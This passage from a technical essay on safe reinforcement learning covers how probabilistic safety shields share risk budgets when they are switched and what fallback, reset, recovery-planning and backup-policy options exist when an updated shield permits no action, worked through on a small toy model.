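which gives b ≈ 0.010. If a new shield took over at this point with a fresh budget of 0.05, the total risk could reach 0.04 + 0.96 · 0.05 = 0.088. If the agent had ten fresh budgets in a row and used up each of them, its chance of survival would be 60% again, as with a shield that has no memory.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute only one shield, but their budget suggests a rule for switching. The new shield should inherit the remaining budget unchanged, and the switch should be allowed only if that budget is at least as large as the new shield's upper bound on the risk from the current state. The two-state task shows why this works, because the agent has to divide its budget of 0.5 before it knows which state it will reach. If it reserves the budget of 1 that the fatal action on the left requires, it has nothing left for the right, and no later switch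 can add more.

The general proof assumes that the true probabilities lie within the confidence sets of both shields. At every step, either shield keeps the average budget over the possible successors at or below the current budget, and a switch doesn't change the budget. The average therefore never rises above its initial value. Since every crash counts as 1, the probability of a crash can't exceed that value either.

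If the new shield's bound for the current state is 0.03 and only 0.010 of the risk budget remains, the system has to keep the old shield for now. That is safe only if the old shield is still valid. Suppose the new data show that the earlier action had a 0.08 probability of causing a crash. Then the agent had already exceeded its total budget of 0.05 before the switch, even though it didn't crash, and no method of transferring the budget to the new shield can undo that.

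## What can an agent do when the new shield permits nothing?

Suppose the agent in the toy model is in C when another machine's slip reveals that "hold" can end in a crash. The new winning region is {A, B, D}, and the new shield permits no action in C. Switching shields at a better time wouldn't help, because C was already dangerous under the old shield. Assume again that "hold" crashes with probability 0.02 and otherwise leaves the agent in C, while "go" crashes with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to D, which is safe forever.

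The better action depends on how long the agent has to survive. Holding for five steps carries a risk of 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%, slightly less than the risk of leaving, but holding for a hundred steps carries a risk of 87%.

### Taking the least bad action

The simplest response is to take the safest action available, or one that is nearly as safe. Let p(s, a) be the highest achievable probability of staying safe for h steps after taking action a in state s. Where no action meets the tolerated risk θ, Brorholt and colleagues permit every action with

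p(s, a) ≥ max p(s, a′) − κ,

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ in s, and κ is 0.01 by default. This fallback needs only the risks that the system has already computed, and it always leaves the agent at least one action.

In C, the fallback gives different answers for different horizons:

| Horizon h | Risk of "hold" | Risk of "go" | Permitted with κ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.059 | 0.100 | hold |
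| 5 | 0.096 | 0.100 | hold, go |
| 6 | 0.114 | 0.100 | go |
| 100 | 0.118 | 0.100 | go |

With a horizon of h = 3 steps, the shield permits only "hold". The horizon restarts at every step, so the agent has to keep holding, and if it has 100 steps left, it will probably crash. With h = 5, the shield also permits "go", but an agent that prefers holding can still hold at every step. From h = 6 on, the shield permits only "go", although a larger κ can make it permit "hold" again. With h = 100 and κ = 0.02, for example, it permits both actions. "Hold" looks only slightly worse than "go" because the calculation assumes that the agent will leave at the next step, but an agent that prefers holding can put off leaving every time.

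Each use of the fallback can raise the risk by up to κ above the lowest achievable level, so with κ = 0.01, 20 uses can raise it by up to 0.2. Heck and colleagues show the same weakness in shields that block an action only if it is much riskier than the safest one. Setting κ to zero prevents this buildup but usually leaves the agent with only one permitted action.

Galesloot and colleagues add the fallback as a practical measure. Their safety theorem assumes that every state has an action within the limit, so it doesn't cover the states where the fallback applies. In their Pacman task, θ and κ are both 0.01. If the safest action in a state has a risk of 0.02, the shield permits risks of up to 0.03, three times the stated limit.

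Brorholt and colleagues plot how often their shield used the fallback but don't tabulate the rates. In four of the five environments, fallback use was common only before the first update or two, although the robust PAC estimator sometimes remained too imprecise for this to hold. In the aircraft task, the default shield kept using the fallback most of the time.

When no action meets the limit θ, that limit no longer determines what the agent may do. If θ is 0.05, lowering it to 0.01 changes nothing. The fallback has no upper limit on risk, so the shield permits the safest action even if its risk is 0.6. In most steps of the aircraft task, no action met the 5% limit, so the 8.3% of unsafe episodes are not a failure to enforce that limit at each step.

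### Stopping or starting again

Hashimoto and colleagues apply their shield only inside the current safe set. If the agent leaves the set, they end the episode or reset the environment. In a simulator, this moves the agent from C back to A at no risk.

If the agent is a physical machine, someone has to fetch it, and it has to survive until they arrive. Waiting in C is about as risky as leaving if help takes five steps, but the risk of waiting rises to 18% if help takes ten. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that reset and recovery mechanisms may be unrealistic in physical systems.

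Resets can also distort learning. In the paper's MountainCar task, the agent loses one point for every step before the goal. If the learner treats a reset as the normal end of an episode, it may learn to leave the safe set to stop losing points. The paper doesn't report how many resets occurred, and a run could still count as safe if it was reset while within the prescribed limits on position and speed.

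Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, use stopping as the first of four fallbacks, which the robot tries in order:

1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance.
2. Reverse to the most recent state in which the shield permitted something.
3. Generate more candidate actions and check those.
4. Ask a human operator to take over.

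In C, none of these removes the danger. Stopping means choosing "hold", the agent cannot return to B, and the shield has already rejected both actions. An operator might help, but the agent would have to hold until one responded.

One of the few experiments to count how often a shield permits no action simulated a robot arm for 600 episodes per configuration. The arm needed a fallback in 11% of episodes with the shield alone and in 8% when a learned model also ranked the candidate actions, a difference that could be due to chance. Recovery succeeded in 63% of cases with the shield alone and 70% with the ranking added. The shield alone cut the share of episodes with collisions from 18% to 4%, but raised the share in which the robot got stuck from 12% to 17%.

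These rates are weak evidence about changing shields, because the shield was fixed. It also checked only 16 candidate actions at a time, so an empty result didn't mean that no safe action existed. Brorholt and colleagues do recompute their shield, but only between episodes, so neither experiment measures how often a new shield leaves an agent with no permitted action in the middle of an episode.

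### Planning the way back

An agent outside the winning region W can also look for the safest route back in. Let v(s) be the highest achievable probability of reaching W from s without a crash. It is 1 in W and 0 in unsafe states. In all other states,

v(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′).

In C, this gives v = max(0.98 · v, 0.9) = 0.9, so the agent should take "go" immediately. Each "hold" beforehand would multiply its chance of success by 0.98.

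Outside W, every action leaves some chance of moving closer to a crash. In a finite model, the agent must therefore eventually return to W or crash, so 1 − v(s) is also the lowest achievable probability of ever crashing. The plan accounts for crashes at any future step, so it avoids the mistake that the fallback makes with h = 3.

If the probabilities are uncertain, the system can assume the worst ones the intervals allow, as Galesloot and colleagues do when they calculate the chance of reaching a target. If the crash probability of "go" lies between 0.053 and 0.147, the agent's return probability is at least 0.853, provided the intervals are correct. PRISM and Storm can both do this calculation. The system can run it for every state whenever it computes a new shield, so that a stranded agent only has to look up its next action.

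The method works only if there is a region W to return to. If W is empty, v is 0 everywhere and can't be used to rank actions. With a probabilistic shield, the agent can instead aim for states where some action meets the limit, but on arrival it still faces a risk of up to θ over the next h steps. The data are also likely to be poorest for dangerous states, where the plan depends on them most, because earlier shields kept the agent away from those states.

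### Keeping a way back in reserve

The fourth response has to start before the update, with a shield that permits an action only if the agent could still reach a trusted safe state afterwards under every model the data allow. Suppose a clamp secures the agent in A, so staying there is safe whatever the learned model contains. From B, the agent can return to A with "back". From C, neither action leads to A, so this shield would have blocked "go" in B from the start, and the agent would not have been in C when the slip appeared.

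The drawback is that the agent can't reach D either. Even after later data rule out a crash from "go" in C, the shield still blocks the route because D has no way back to A. To unblock it, the designers would have to establish that D is also a trusted state.

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) define safety by whether the agent can get back. They point out that standard exploration methods assume every state remains reachable from every other, whereas most physical systems would break before they had explored much. Restricting exploration to exactly the policies that guarantee the agent can get back is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm probably doesn't exist. Their algorithm is efficient because it considers only some of those policies, so it may miss the best one.

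Turchetta and colleagues tested the value of a return route with a simulated rover on a 120 by 70 metre area of Martian terrain. When the rover didn't have to be able to return, it soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. The full method, which includes this requirement, explored more than 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach.

A reserve can also be a backup policy. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train one policy for reward and another to minimise the probability of a crash. At step t, the agent may take the first policy's action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup is below a limit εₜ. Otherwise the backup chooses the action, so the agent always has an action available. They state that the total risk stays within ε if the limits add up to at most ε and the backup's risk from the initial state is below ε.

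Those conditions are slightly too weak. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the backup has to act first, with a crash probability of 0.04 on that step and no risk afterwards. If the next limit is 0.025, the agent may then take an action with a risk of 0.02. The total risk is 0.04 + 0.96 · 0.02 ≈ 0.059, which exceeds ε. The budget therefore has to cover the backup's initial risk as well as the step limits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) avoids the problem by requiring the system to start in a set where the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. The learned policy may act only if the backup could return the system to that set within N steps with high enough probability.

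For runs of unlimited length, the limits have to shrink over time. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest one sequence that, for ε = 0.05, falls from about 0.03 at the start to 0.000003 by the hundredth step. By then, the backup takes over unless the proposed action is almost free of risk. If the transition probabilities are unknown, their guarantee also requires many visits to every state-action pair, including dangerous ones. With a horizon of 100 and a limit of 0.0005 per step, the required number of visits per pair is on the order of 40 billion times the number of states. In their experiments on small models, the method still reached the required safety level in almost all cases with far less data.

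A reserve is only as reliable as the trusted state or action behind it. In the train example of Feng and colleagues, braking is always allowed, and maximum braking can serve as the backup as long as the brakes achieve the force assumed in the proof. An update can also break a reserve. If new data showed that "back" in B could lead to X, the agent in B would no longer have a safe route home. This can't happen if the new confidence sets lie inside the old ones, because the shield's check of the route already covered every model that remains possible.

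### Real danger or a noisy estimate

An agent may be outside the permitted region because its situation is dangerous or because an estimate has moved by chance. Brorholt and colleagues note that their shield does not distinguish an action known to be risky from one with too little data. Computing both the optimistic and the robust risk helps separate these cases. If even the optimistic risk exceeds the limit, the danger is real unless the intervals are wrong. If only the robust risk exceeds it, the data don't show whether the situation is dangerous.

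With the error probability used earlier for the toy model, 10 crashes in 100 tries of "go" give a Hoeffding interval of 0 to 0.248 for the crash probability, and 100 crashes in 1,000 tries give 0.053 to 0.147. The estimate is 0.1 in both cases, but only the larger dataset is enough to show that the crash probability exceeds a limit of 0.05.

If the danger is real, the agent should follow the safest route back at once. In the original example, each further "hold" adds risk and gains nothing. But the same plan can do harm when it is unclear whether the danger is real. Suppose two slips in quick succession bring the total for "hold" from seven to nine in about 1,000 tries. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the slip probability rises from about 0.016 to 0.018. This pushes the worst-case three-step risk just above 0.05, so the shield withdraws "hold". A worst-case return plan then sends the agent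 through "go", at a risk of 0.1, even though the true risk of "hold" may still be within the limit.

The estimated slip probability is 0.009, so holding for up to 11 steps would be less risky than leaving. The agent can also choose "go" after holding, but it can't undo "go". If the episode is nearly over or better data are on the way, the agent should probably wait. If it has 100 steps left and no prospect of better data, it should leave even if the estimate is right, because holding that long has a risk of about 60%.

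When a noisy estimate leaves an agent with no permitted action, the agent should give more weight to the best estimates, the time remaining and whether an action can be reversed. It may also be worth trying a doubtful action to learn more about it, provided the worst-case risk is tolerable, but there is no such reason to try an action already known to be dangerous. Neither Brorholt and colleagues nor Zhong and colleagues breaks down the fallback counts by cause, so it is unknown how often noise alone leaves an agent without a permitted action.
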